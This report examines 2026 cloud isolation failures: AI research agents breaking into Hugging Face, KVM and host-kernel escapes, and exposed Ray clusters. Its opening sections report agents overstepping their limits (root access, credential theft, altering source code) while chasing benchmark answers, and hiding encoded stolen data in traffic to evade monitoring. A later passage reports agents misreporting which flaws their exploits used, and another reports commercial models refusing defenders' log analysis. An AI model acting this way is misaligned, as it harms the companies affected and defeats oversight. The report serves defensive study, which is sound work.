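The agents ran code on 41 of the dataset server's production workers, the processes that handle uploaded data. OpenAI confirms that they gained root access to at least one node, and noze describes a group of agent-controlled programs running on eleven nodes. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also found a key to the company's private network and used it to get around the network restrictions on its source code.

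The confirmed loss for customers was much smaller. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face identified five datasets, all containing solutions to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym, along with logs of search queries. OpenAI's report lists a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

The agents also read the dataset server's internal database. Anzenna attributes this to a fixed password readable in the pod. Hugging Face's network logs ruled out bulk copying from that database, according to noze. The platform's main database accepted connections only from listed addresses, and two attempts to connect to it failed.

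Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published container images and software packages passed verification. The agents did get write access to source code. They modified a private repository, opened a draft change and started an automated build, but nobody merged the change, and it never reached production.

The agents were looking for answers to a test, so the small loss of customer data is weak evidence of how well Hugging Face's defences would have protected private models. A criminal with the same administrator access could have searched for weights to sell or altered models that other companies download.

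### Detection and repair

Hugging Face credits its AI-assisted monitoring with the discovery. Language models sort its security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts revealed the intrusion. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several monitoring systems raised signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not give them high enough priority or connect them in time. Both accounts can be true if the company connected the signals late. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

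Reconstructing the attack was also difficult. The agents sent commands and stolen data through public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face itself, so the traffic went to addresses with good reputations. They also encoded the data, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding it. A company that relied on the simple search would have left many stolen credentials in use.

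Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

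For several days, neither company knew that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so it had contained the intrusion before anyone knew the source. OpenAI had not noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

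Hugging Face fixed both flaws in the dataset server, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run and, according to noze, blocked pods from reaching the metadata service.

OpenAI also made changes. It now requires the research workloads involved to run in microVMs, and it initially cut off all their outbound network access. The microVM requirement addresses a weakness the agents exploited on 19 July, when they used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to get from a container to its host inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

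### The 2024 lessons after the intrusion

The intrusion confirms Wiz's warning about untrusted uploads and shows that it applies to datasets as well as models. The agents could still have got in if Hugging Face had moved every model to Safetensors, because the faults were in the software that read datasets. Any service that opens customers' files needs the same isolation as one that runs their models.

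The warning about node credentials also proved correct when the 2026 attack on Hugging Face used the same route. Wiz had recommended closing that route in 2024, but noze reports that Hugging Face blocked it for pods across the cluster only after the attack. The public accounts do not explain why it was open in 2026. Hugging Face may have changed the setting only where Wiz had found the problem, or a later change may have undone the fix.

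Closing the metadata route alone would not have been enough. The agents had already read credentials from a worker's files, and the connector's excessive rights were a separate mistake. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Agents can try many routes quickly, so an operator has less time to find and correct an old permission before an attacker uses it.

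Some evidence also suggests that isolation between customers works. During the same attack, the agents gained root access in a customer's container on Modal, a cloud service for running code, and used it as a base. According to both Modal and OpenAI's report, Modal's platform and isolation were not compromised, and the accounts describe no spread from that container to other customers.

It is harder to say how much a virtual machine around each dataset worker would have helped Hugging Face. The virtual machine would probably have made root access to the node harder to get, but it would not have protected the passwords inside the worker or corrected the connector's rights. Neither company reports that the agents overwrote other customers' images, so the intrusion is not evidence for or against Wiz's finding about the shared image registry.

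No independent investigator has publicly confirmed how far the damage went. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed events at OpenAI's request, but their review covered only 7 to 13 July and focused on how the agents worked together. The finding that customers lost only five datasets therefore relies mainly on Hugging Face's own logs.

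## Januscape: a virtual machine escape that depends on a host setting

Giving each tenant a virtual machine protects the other tenants only if the hypervisor has no flaw that a guest can exploit. On 6 July 2026 the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed such a flaw in KVM. Januscape, or CVE-2026-53359, lets a guest crash its host and, according to Kim, take it over. The attack works only on Intel and AMD servers that offer guests nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Recent Linux versions turn nested virtualization on by default.

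### How KVM translates memory addresses

The operating system gives each program its own set of memory addresses, and the processor uses page tables to translate these into real addresses in the computer's memory. The tables map memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, so they don't need an entry for every byte.

In a virtual machine, the guest's operating system translates a program's address into what looks like a physical address, but that address exists only inside the guest. The host then translates it into a location in the server's actual memory. This second translation also keeps guests apart, because a guest can reach only the memory that the host's tables list for it.

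In KVM's early years, processors could not do the second translation. KVM Forum's *Shadowy depths of the KVM MMU* (2007), a set of conference slides, describes how the hypervisor instead combined both translations in software and stored the result in shadow page tables. It then had to keep these in sync with the guest's own tables, and do so quickly. Later Intel and AMD processors can do both translations themselves, so KVM normally no longer needs the shadow tables.

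KVM still uses shadow page tables for nested virtualization. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that an address in a nested guest needs three translations, one each for the nested guest, the guest and the host. The processor can do only two, so KVM combines the guest and host translations in shadow tables. Anyone with root privileges in a guest can make the host run this old code by starting a nested guest.

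Nested virtualization has been on by default since Linux kernel version 4.20, according to the kernel documentation page *Running nested guests with KVM*, although a distribution can override this. Developers use it to test software on several operating systems, and some operating systems use virtualization internally to isolate applications. A company that runs microVMs for AI agents inside a rented virtual machine needs it too.

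However, most guests never start a guest of their own, so the shadow code was available on many servers but rarely ran. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that this is why the code received so little review in the 16 years before Kim found the flaw.

### A record that KVM only half checked

KVM keeps a record for each shadow table, including a frame number that identifies a page of guest memory and a role that describes the kind of table. Part of the role determines how KVM works out which guest page each entry refers to. If the entries cover one continuous block, KVM stores only the first page number and counts up from there. Otherwise the entries can point anywhere, and KVM stores a page number for each entry.

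When KVM needed a shadow table, it looked for an existing one to reuse. It compared the frame number but not the role, so it could treat a table whose entries pointed anywhere as if it mapped a continuous block.

This caused an error in a second list, the reverse map, which records the shadow entries that point to each guest page. Suppose KVM wrongly reuses a record for a block that starts at page 1,024, and the table's fourth entry actually points to page 7,000. KVM lists that entry under page 7,000. When it later removes the table, it counts up from 1,024 to find the fourth entry's page, so it looks under page 1,027 and leaves the listing under 7,000 in place. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53359*, which republishes the kernel developers' description, KVM then frees the shadow table's memory while the reverse map still points to it. Other kernel code later follows that pointer, which is an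 error called a use-after-free.

The kernel usually detects the inconsistency and halts to prevent further damage (The Hacker News, 2026), which crashes the host and every guest on it. In rarer cases, the kernel has already reused the freed memory elsewhere, and KVM's cleanup overwrites part of it. An attacker can control where this write lands but not what it contains. Kim says he turned this limited write into an exploit that runs code as root on the host.

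### The conditions and the evidence for a takeover

An attacker needs both nested virtualization and root in the guest. Customers who rent a virtual machine usually have root. An intruder with only an ordinary account in the guest would first need another flaw, such as Dirty Frag, to get it. The fault is in the kernel, so Januscape does not depend on the program that emulates the guest's devices.

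Kim published a demonstration that crashes the host, but he has not released the takeover exploit. The best evidence for the takeover is a reward from kvmCTF, Google's programme for finding flaws in KVM. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) lists rewards of $250,000 for a full escape and $20,000 for a denial of service, and limits them to previously unknown flaws. Entrants get access to a guest and must obtain proof from its host.

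The Hacker News reports only that Kim entered Januscape in the programme and that the top reward is $250,000. The Russian magazine Xakep reports that he received the full amount, as does the headline of a news report reposted on TagTeam, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*. If both are right, Google accepted the entry as a full escape, since a crash would have earned far less.

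The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* from July 2026 reports no known attacks. Severity scores differ because a crash is much easier to cause than a takeover. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* scores the flaw 7.8 and rates the attack complexity as high, while the main CVE record's score of 8.8 is based on low complexity.

The faulty code had been in Linux since August 2010. The one-line fix adds a comparison of the role. Linux developers merged it on 19 June 2026 and released corrected stable versions on 4 July, two days before Kim's disclosure. Many operators still could not install it because they get their kernels from a distributor. On 11 July, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) listed the fix as pending for every affected release of Ubuntu. Claranet (2026), which manages servers for other companies, also had to act before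 a ready-made package was available for its hosts.

### The companion flaw and the local risk

Linux developers had already fixed a related fault, CVE-2026-46113, in May. That fault also left an outdated entry in the reverse map, but the frame number was mismatched rather than the role. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-46113* reproduces the developers' explanation that KVM's method of counting up page numbers fails if the guest's page tables change between two runs of the guest.

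The May fix did not stop Januscape. According to the kernel description in Debian's *CVE-2026-53359*, "a similar hole" remained because the frame number could match even when the role did not. A host therefore needs both fixes, much as NVIDIA's toolkit needed a second update because the first was incomplete. Cybersecurity Help's *Use-after-free in Linux kernel* (2026) had rated the May flaw as low severity and listed only denial of service. An operator who postponed the update because of that rating would have left a flaw that any tenant with root might use to crash the host.

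Januscape can also threaten a server that runs no virtual machines. Linux programs create virtual machines through a device file, /dev/kvm. If every user can open this file, an ordinary user can create a guest, control its kernel and use the flaw to become root on the server. Kim says Red Hat Enterprise Linux lets every user open it. Arnold says Ubuntu limits access to root and a group of privileged users. He adds that ordinary containers cannot create such virtual machines, although containers running with extra privileges may be able to. A research group whose members share a Linux server for training should check the file's permissions.

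### Turning off nested virtualization

Turning off nested virtualization on the host blocks the attack without a new kernel. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) told operators of the cloud platform to apply a mitigation immediately. Cozystack runs on Talos Linux, whose developers had not yet released a version with the fix.

The change prevents customers from running their own virtual machines inside a guest. It also interrupts every guest on the host, much as a reboot would. Arnold's instructions begin with stopping all virtual machines, because the operator has to unload KVM and load it again. The change is least disruptive before the host has any tenants.

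### OVHcloud patches a million virtual machines

The cloud provider OVHcloud runs about a million virtual machines on tens of thousands of hosts, most of them with KVM. Its *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patching campaign* describes how the company updated all of these hosts in July 2026. The alert arrived on the afternoon of 7 July, and by evening OVHcloud's engineers had added the fix to the company's own kernel. In their test, the exploit crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes but did not crash a patched one.

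OVHcloud considered five options.

| Option | Benefit | OVHcloud's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for official patched kernels | Less work | Rejected: hosts would stay exposed until someone else released a fix |
| Patch the kernel while it runs | No reboot | Rejected: the kernel must permit changes to itself, which weakens hardening and makes a break-in harder to detect; it could also make hosts unstable |
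| Turn off nested virtualization | Stops the attack | Rejected: the company did not know which customers used it, and says it needs the feature to move running guests between hosts |
| Move running guests to patched hosts | Almost no interruption | Used only for critical machines: doing this everywhere would have taken months |
| Add the fix to its own kernel and reboot every host | A lasting fix within days | Chosen, although it would interrupt customers |

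OVHcloud's most debatable decision was to keep nested virtualization on. The company says moving guests depends on the feature but does not explain why. One likely reason is that a running guest expects the same processor features on its new host. OVHcloud's other reason was that it could not see who used the feature. A provider could avoid that problem by requiring customers to request nested virtualization, keeping those who do on separate hosts, and leaving it off everywhere else.

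OVHcloud decided to reboot hosts without asking each customer for consent. It first installed the new kernel on all of them, so if an attacker crashed a host before its planned reboot, the host would restart with the fix. The reboots began on 8 July in Sydney, where the company has fewer hosts and night falls during European office hours.

OVHcloud started with its cheaper virtual private servers. Each host there has several hundred guests, and the company thought it very likely that some customers would try the public demonstration on their own machines. Its Public Cloud hosts have fewer but more powerful guests, which often run databases and other sensitive systems.

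To limit disruption, OVHcloud paused a round of reboots if more than 15 hosts were down at once in its largest regions, or more than five elsewhere. It also tried not to reboot two hosts at the same time if they held machines from the same customer project, so that a customer with copies on several hosts would keep some of them running. The company says it did this in most cases but could not guarantee it.

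### What the campaign cost

OVHcloud's timeline shows that the operation finished 11 days after the alert, although the company describes it as taking one week. That is still fast. OVHcloud rebooted about 6,000 hosts on the first night, whereas a scenario in conference slides published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, gives operators 90 days to update more than 10,000 hosts, or about 100 a day.

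Between 20 and 30 of those 6,000 hosts did not come back online on their own, because of failed memory modules, wrong firmware settings or inactive network cards. At that rate, an operator would have to repair 33 to 50 machines by hand for every 10,000 it reboots. OVHcloud had technicians waiting at each data centre.

Software problems affected more customers. In the first European round, virtual machines stayed off after their hosts restarted because two management programs on the host conflicted. The engineers found the cause on the second day. That evening, monitoring showed corrupted data on several virtual machines in three clusters, probably because the hosts had rebooted during a disk write. OVHcloud then gave virtual machines 60 seconds to shut down before forcing them off. In Paris, two of its management systems blocked each other for about two hours.

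Many customers did not know what was happening. OVHcloud at first avoided a public status page because it did not want to reveal which regions were still unpatched. Nearly 90,000 customers in one region had received no notice, and OVHcloud ruled out mass email because it feared a flood of support requests. It added a warning to its customer website only on the third day. In the OVHcloud Community thread *Important maintenance on Public Cloud/VPS underway for several days*, a customer with two servers reported two or three alerts for each within a day and a night. Another suspected the reason but thought it better not to discuss it publicly.

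OVHcloud says it stayed silent because more detail would have encouraged people to try the exploit. This is a weak reason to withhold warnings, because the exploit was already public and customers can prepare for a reboot without knowing its cause. The company says it needs to inform customers earlier next time. It also expects to need the emergency procedure again, because more kernel flaws are likely.

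### What a host crash costs an AI service

Neither Kim nor OVHcloud describes the effect on AI workloads, but a few simple assumptions allow a rough estimate. *Upcoming Reboots* (2026), a notice from MIT's computing laboratory CSAIL, lists an expected downtime of 15 to 30 minutes for each virtual machine during planned host reboots. The examples here use 30 minutes, although recovery from a crash could take longer.

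Suppose a company serves a chatbot from four identical virtual machines, each on a different host. If one host crashes, the service loses a quarter of its capacity, and users whose requests were running on that host lose their answers. If the four machines were each 60% busy, the other three can take over the work and run at 80%. If they were each 90% busy, the remaining three can handle only five-sixths of the requests until the fourth returns.

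A service with only one machine is down for the full 30 minutes. It then needs about two minutes to reload its model, assuming 140 gigabytes of weights and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. An attacker whose guest restarts automatically could repeat the attack. If each crash takes two minutes to cause, as in OVHcloud's test, the host would be up for only two minutes in every 32. Installing the new kernel before the reboot, as OVHcloud did, prevents repeat crashes because the host restarts with the fix after the first one.

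A training run spread across many GPUs is more fragile. The GPUs usually have to exchange results at every step, so losing one host stops the whole job. The job can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, but it loses the work done since then.

For example, a job might run on 64 hosts with eight GPUs each, 512 in total, with hourly checkpoints and no spare host. A crash at a random time destroys half an hour of work on average, and the job then waits another half hour for the host, so the loss is 512 GPU-hours. With a checkpoint every four hours, the loss rises to 1,280 GPU-hours. If the provider announces a reboot and the customer saves a checkpoint just before it, the loss is 256 GPU-hours.

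Rebooting a customer's hosts at different times protects the chatbot but makes this training job lose more time. If the provider reboots all 64 hosts separately and without warning, the job stops 64 times and loses about 64 hours, compared with about one hour if they all reboot together. Customers who train models therefore need a way to request that all their hosts restart at once. They should also keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete, since a reboot during a disk write can damage the file.

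These losses occur only if an attacker controls a guest, which could be the customer's own, on the same host. A takeover of the host would be worse than these outages because it would also expose the models and data on it.

### ITScape and Zapscape

Kim published two other KVM escapes in 2026, and each needs a different configuration. All three require control of the guest's kernel.

| Escape | Host processor | Nested virtualization | Period in which Linux had the fault |
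|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | Arm, 64-bit | Not listed as a condition | April 2024 to 5 June 2026 |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Intel or AMD | Required | August 2010 to 19 June 2026 |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | AMD, and Intel in some configurations | Required | July 2020 to 21 July 2026 |

The ITScape flaw is in the code that delivers signals from devices to guests on Arm processors. Kim's *ITScape* identifies it as a race condition, meaning the result depends on the order in which two operations run. Operators of Intel and AMD hosts can ignore it, but it matters for AI servers that combine GPUs with Arm processors, where turning off nested virtualization is not a known defence.

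Zapscape is in the same shadow code as Januscape but has a different cause. It arises when KVM reclaims shadow tables to free memory. Kim reports in *Zapscape* that an Intel host is vulnerable only if it offers its guests both the four-level and five-level forms of the processor's second translation. AMD hosts can be vulnerable without this condition.

Turning off nested virtualization protects a host from both Januscape and Zapscape, whereas the Januscape patch does not fix Zapscape. Linux developers fixed Zapscape on 21 July, after OVHcloud had finished its reboots, so any vulnerable host it had just patched against Januscape would have needed another update. Changing the setting does not protect against faults elsewhere in the host kernel, such as the one in its network code behind PwnEscape. Kim expects more KVM flaws and advises operators to set up a patching process for their hosts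 that they can keep up.

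## PwnEscape: a virtual machine escape through the host's network code

Security researcher Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) in mid-October 2026. The flaw is in the host Linux kernel's network code, which also handles traffic from guests, and not in KVM or Firecracker. Yibelo's team used it to read host memory on a commercial service that runs code for AI agents. The team also used it to run code as root on a host in its own laboratory.

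### Vercel Sandbox and its bounty programme

AI agents often write programs, and nobody can be sure in advance what those programs will do. Vercel Sandbox, a service from the cloud company Vercel, runs such code. Vercel (2026) explains that each sandbox has its own Firecracker microVM on a physical server that the company rents whole from Amazon. The customer's code runs in a container inside the microVM. Vercel does not count the container as a security barrier, and assumes that hostile code already has root in it and full control of the microVM's kernel.

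A firewall on the host checks the sandbox's outgoing connections against the customer's rules. It can also add passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so that the code in the sandbox never receives them.

Vercel paid hackers to break out of this arrangement from 18 August to 1 September 2026, offering up to $1 million in total and up to $50,000 per report. The top reward was for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data, and entrants had to demonstrate their attack on a live sandbox. Escapes from the container into the guest did not count. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told The Stack that he wanted to show publicly what the most advanced AI models can and cannot do against real safeguards.

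### A packet that changed after the kernel had checked it

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet starts with a header that includes the destination and the header's own length. The packet also carries a checksum, a number calculated from the contents and used to detect damage in transit. To save work, a guest can leave the checksum unfinished and attach a note that specifies where the host should write it. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, the host kernel did not check this note well enough.

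The kernel checked that the packet's header was valid, and later wrote the missing checksum at the position given in the guest's note. That position could be inside the header, so the write could change the recorded header length. The kernel did not check the header again, so it used the new length to copy the header even when that length exceeded the whole packet. The copy then included 32 bytes of neighbouring host memory, which left the host with the outgoing packet. An attacker could repeat this as often as they liked.

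The first NVIDIA toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132, had the same kind of gap between checking something and using it. The fault behind PwnEscape is much older. Gerke traces it in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008, so it is about two years older than the fault behind Januscape.

The corrected kernel drops packets whose notes would place the checksum inside the header. Gerke reports that Michael S. Tsirkin, the developer responsible, calls this an additional safeguard and that a wider check of the guests' notes is still to come. Operators should therefore expect at least one more update.

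Updating Firecracker does not fix PwnEscape, because the fault is in the host's kernel. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw from April in Firecracker's own code for virtual devices, which let root in a guest crash the Firecracker process and, under further conditions, perhaps run code on the host. Operators could fix that flaw by installing a new version of Firecracker. Yibelo's laboratory ran a later version than the corrected ones, and PwnEscape still worked.

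PwnEscape also weakens E2B's argument about Copy Fail, that an attacker would need a Firecracker escape to get out of one of its microVMs. A guest's network traffic still passes through the host's kernel, and a flaw there can let an attacker escape by bypassing Firecracker's code.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of five products that run AI-generated code, found that microVMs, gVisor-style kernels and ordinary containers differ clearly on every architectural measure, but concluded that no single measure is enough to judge a product. A microVM has few virtual devices, but they usually include a network card, which relies on a large body of old kernel code.

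### Results in production and in the laboratory

The first press reports overstated what the team had shown on Vercel's systems. Clubic's later *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the team took full control of a host only on its own machines. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* had relayed a bounty notice according to which an attacker could get from the microVM to the host, and from there read, change and run code in other customers' sandboxes. The fault was also outside KVM, although Rauch had announced a "KVM zero day", meaning a previously unknown flaw in KVM.

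| Result | Where the team showed it |
|---|---|
| Reading host memory, about 32 bytes per packet | Vercel's production systems |
| Crashing a host and all its guests | Apparently the team's laboratory |
| Running code as root on the host | The team's laboratory |
| Reading or changing another customer's data | No public demonstration; the bounty notice lists it as a consequence |

Yibelo received the maximum reward of $50,000. Vercel based rewards on the greatest impact an entrant could demonstrate, so it evidently considered the leak a serious threat to other customers' data. The payment is not evidence that anyone took over a production host, and Cybernews and Clubic both report no confirmed attacks by criminals.

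On its own, the leak mainly threatens short secrets, whereas root on the host would expose the model weights too. Each packet leaks 32 bytes, which is enough for a modern encryption key. Copying 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 4.4 billion packets, or 12 hours at 100,000 packets a second, even if every packet returned a new piece of the right memory. An attacker could not count on that, because the leak returns whatever happens to lie next to the packet in memory.

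Vercel's firewall makes those short secrets more valuable because it adds credentials on the host. This keeps the credentials away from hostile code in the sandbox, but PwnEscape exposes the host's side of the boundary. There are no reports that the leaked memory contained any credentials.

### What the Firecracker jailer restricts

PwnEscape is a software flaw, and the lasting remedy is a patch. According to Gerke, Vercel had not misconfigured its servers. ITLDC's *CVE-2026-99999*, a hosting company's advice to operators, says that careless settings in management panels such as Proxmox do not cause the flaw and that changing the panel does not remove it.

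iTnews notes that Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer in the laboratory. Operators are not meant to run it this way in production, so the result proves less about production systems.

Each Firecracker microVM runs as an ordinary process on the host, so an attacker who takes over that process gains its privileges. A companion program, the jailer, removes most of those privileges before the guest starts. It runs Firecracker as an unprivileged user, in a single directory and with its own namespaces. A seccomp filter then blocks system calls that Firecracker does not need. An attacker who took over a jailed process would have little access to the host and would need another flaw to reach other customers' machines. In Yibelo's laboratory, the attacker's code ran as root partly because Firecracker was running as root.

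The jailer could not have stopped the leak. It restricts the Firecracker process, but the kernel handles the guest's packets with full privileges, no matter which user Firecracker runs as. For the same reason, the jailer could not stop a crash in the kernel's network code.

Whether the jailer would have stopped the takeover is less certain. The kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, and Yibelo's team says it could make limited changes to kernel memory, which might let an attacker lift the restrictions. The team has not published a takeover of a jailed Firecracker, so operators have reason to use the jailer but no test that shows how well it protects against this flaw.

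Another setting, running the guest without a network card, would close this route for some workloads because the guest would have no packets to send. This would suit an agent that only needs to run calculations on files already in its sandbox, but not a model server, which has to receive requests.

### AWS's statement and the two severity scores

Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in a bulletin of 15 October that PwnEscape did not affect EC2, which rents out servers, or Lambda and Fargate, which run customers' code without giving them a server to manage. AWS said customers using these services did not need to take any action, but gave no technical reason why the services were unaffected.

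AWS's statement probably covers only the hosts that AWS runs itself, which would explain the leak at Vercel even though Vercel runs on EC2. Vercel likely rents whole physical servers and runs its own host kernel on them, so it is responsible for that kernel. An AI company that rents bare metal from a cloud provider and divides it into virtual machines is also responsible for its host kernel.

It is not known why AWS's own hosts were unaffected. They may handle guests' traffic differently, or AWS may have patched them before the bulletin. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* relays the researchers' statement that Vercel identified and warned other affected providers, which would have made an early fix possible. Fargate is not immune to kernel flaws, since AWS (2026) listed it in May among the services that needed new versions to fix a different one.

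Organisations also score PwnEscape differently. The Linux kernel's CVE team gives it 9.3, or critical. Red Hat, Amazon and the Linux distributor SUSE give it 8.8 because they assume an attacker first needs some privileges inside the guest. As with Red Hat's rating of NVIDIAScape, that assumption does not suit a sandbox provider, whose customers already have those privileges, so the provider should use the higher score.

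### Three days and under 700 dollars

Yibelo's team found the flaw in three days using Omega-Pwn, an experimental program that directs an AI model through security research. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and pwn.ai says using the model cost under $700. According to Clubic, people steered the investigation, tested the hypotheses and confirmed the results. The $700 doesn't include the time of these skilled researchers, which may have been the largest expense.

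This is also the cost of a search that succeeded, and there is no public count of the bounty entrants who spent similar sums and found nothing. Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had set a model with publicly available weights and no safeguards to work on the sandbox. The model mapped the guest's kernel and wrote a tool to test it with unexpected inputs, but it did not escape. PwnEscape therefore shows that a small team with a commercial model can find such a flaw cheaply, but not how often such attempts succeed.

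Other cases make it unlikely that this was pure luck. In May 2025, Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the kernel's file-sharing code. Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that when he tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about, it found the flaw in only 8 of 100 runs. By April 2026, the security company Calif had reported in *MAD Bugs* that Anthropic's Claude had found a way from guest to host in QEMU, a widely used program that emulates devices for virtual machines.

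The best figures on cost come from OpenAI. In mid-October 2026 the company had an unreleased model search the parts of the Linux kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents identified 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and that other agents reproduced 1,724 of them. The run produced working attacks on 948 separate flaws, each of which gives an ordinary user root access, at an average cost of about $1,280 per flaw. In July, OpenAI had spent $513,690 on a similar search with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Yibelo's team used, and found 166 such flaws, or about $3,100 each.

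These averages are a better guide than the $700 because they include failed attempts, but they measure a different task. OpenAI's agents began with an account on the machine they attacked, which is roughly the position of a process in a container. A guest in a virtual machine can reach much less of the host's kernel, so the results apply more to containers than to microVMs.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check of the agents' reports. These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own model, although the kernel developers' patches give some outside confirmation.

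### The time left for patching

Fixing PwnEscape took weeks, compared with three days to find it. Entrants had to report by 1 September, and Linux's network developers accepted the fix on 8 October, so probably at least 37 days passed between the report and the acceptance. The fix reached the main kernel on 14 October. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox then released corrected packages, as did Red Hat for some products. SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs at the end of October.

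Secrecy did little to protect hosts in the meantime. Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, reported rediscovering the flaw in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of Vercel's bounty notice. According to Cybernews, the AI assistant Ka used needed only a one-word hint, the name of the standard interface between guests and host devices. Yibelo replied that the flaw was much easier to find once developers were discussing it on public mailing lists. Either way, an attacker could have done the same while most hosts had no patch.

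Hosting companies responded differently. Clubic reports that Netcup began rebooting its hosts into a corrected kernel, while Hetzner first installed a temporary filter using eBPF, a Linux feature for adding small checking programs to a running kernel. Such a filter gives some protection while a distributor prepares the patch, and it avoids an immediate reboot. ITLDC rebooted its customers' servers between 20 and 22 October and expected five to seven minutes of downtime for each.

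More flaws of this age are likely to follow. In July, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs predicted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* that AI-assisted analysis would uncover more 10- and 15-year-old flaws over the next 12 to 18 months. PwnEscape came three months later. Developers are already behind on repairs. Ten days after OpenAI's search began, they had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main kernel, had patches waiting for 43 and were discussing another 299. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst warning that the major distributions are also slow to add finished fixes to the kernels they support.

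Shortly before PwnEscape became public, experts quoted in the same article were advising operators to run untrusted code in microVMs instead of containers. That is still good advice, but operators also need to patch the host.

The size of the reward for finding such flaws legally is also in dispute. Yibelo's $50,000 was a fifth of the reported payment for Januscape, and one engineer claimed that the flaw would sell for $1 million on the black market. Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, proposed a shared fund for flaws that affect every cloud provider, because a single company's bounty reflects only its own risk.

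An operator can install the patch and still have hosts running the old kernel. Operators should confirm after the reboot that the new kernel is running, and check spare machines too, since a host that was switched off during the update can rejoin the cluster months later with the old kernel. Distributors often add a fix to an older kernel without adopting the new version number, so ITLDC advises operators to check the distributor's bulletin instead of comparing version numbers.

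## GPU servers open to the internet: Ray clusters and monitoring tools

An intruder does not need to escape from a container or virtual machine if the operator has left a control page open to the internet. Since at least September 2023, criminals have entered AI clusters this way through Ray, a program that spreads work over many machines. Most wanted the processors for mining cryptocurrency, but the same access exposed models, datasets and passwords. In October 2026, one group also made the GPUs it was using appear idle by falsifying their readings. Operators leave monitoring tools open too, and a 2026 study found more than 2,000 GPU servers that revealed details of their hardware to anyone who queried them.

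### How Ray runs the jobs it receives

Training a model or preparing its data often takes more than one machine. Ray, an open-source framework developed by Anyscale, lets a developer write one Python program and run parts of it across a cluster. Ray tracks which processors and GPUs are free and starts each part on a machine with enough of them.

A developer runs code on a Ray cluster by sending a job to the Jobs API, which is part of Ray's web dashboard. A job is a command plus any files it needs. Every team's training code is different, so Ray cannot limit jobs to a list of safe commands and runs whatever command it receives. That command can read any file or password that the account running Ray can read.

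In CVE-2023-48022, the interface does not check who is sending a job. Only colleagues can reach it on a closed network, but if the operator opens the dashboard to the internet, anyone can run commands on the cluster. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 for the flaw.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were using the flaw, and named the campaign ShadowRay. In Oligo's later report, *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) write that the first campaign had compromised thousands of servers. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords, keys and data from running AI jobs.

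Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a vulnerability. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the maintainers say that Ray should run in a strictly controlled network and that operators have to provide security and isolation outside the cluster. The maintainers fixed some related problems but not this one. They published deployment advice, and Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet.

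The maintainers are right that Ray is meant to run other people's code, so no patch could remove that ability, but a login would have limited who could use it. The assumption that the network can be trusted is also weak. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the agents started in one pod and moved to other internal systems, and an intruder in that position could use a Ray cluster that had no login.

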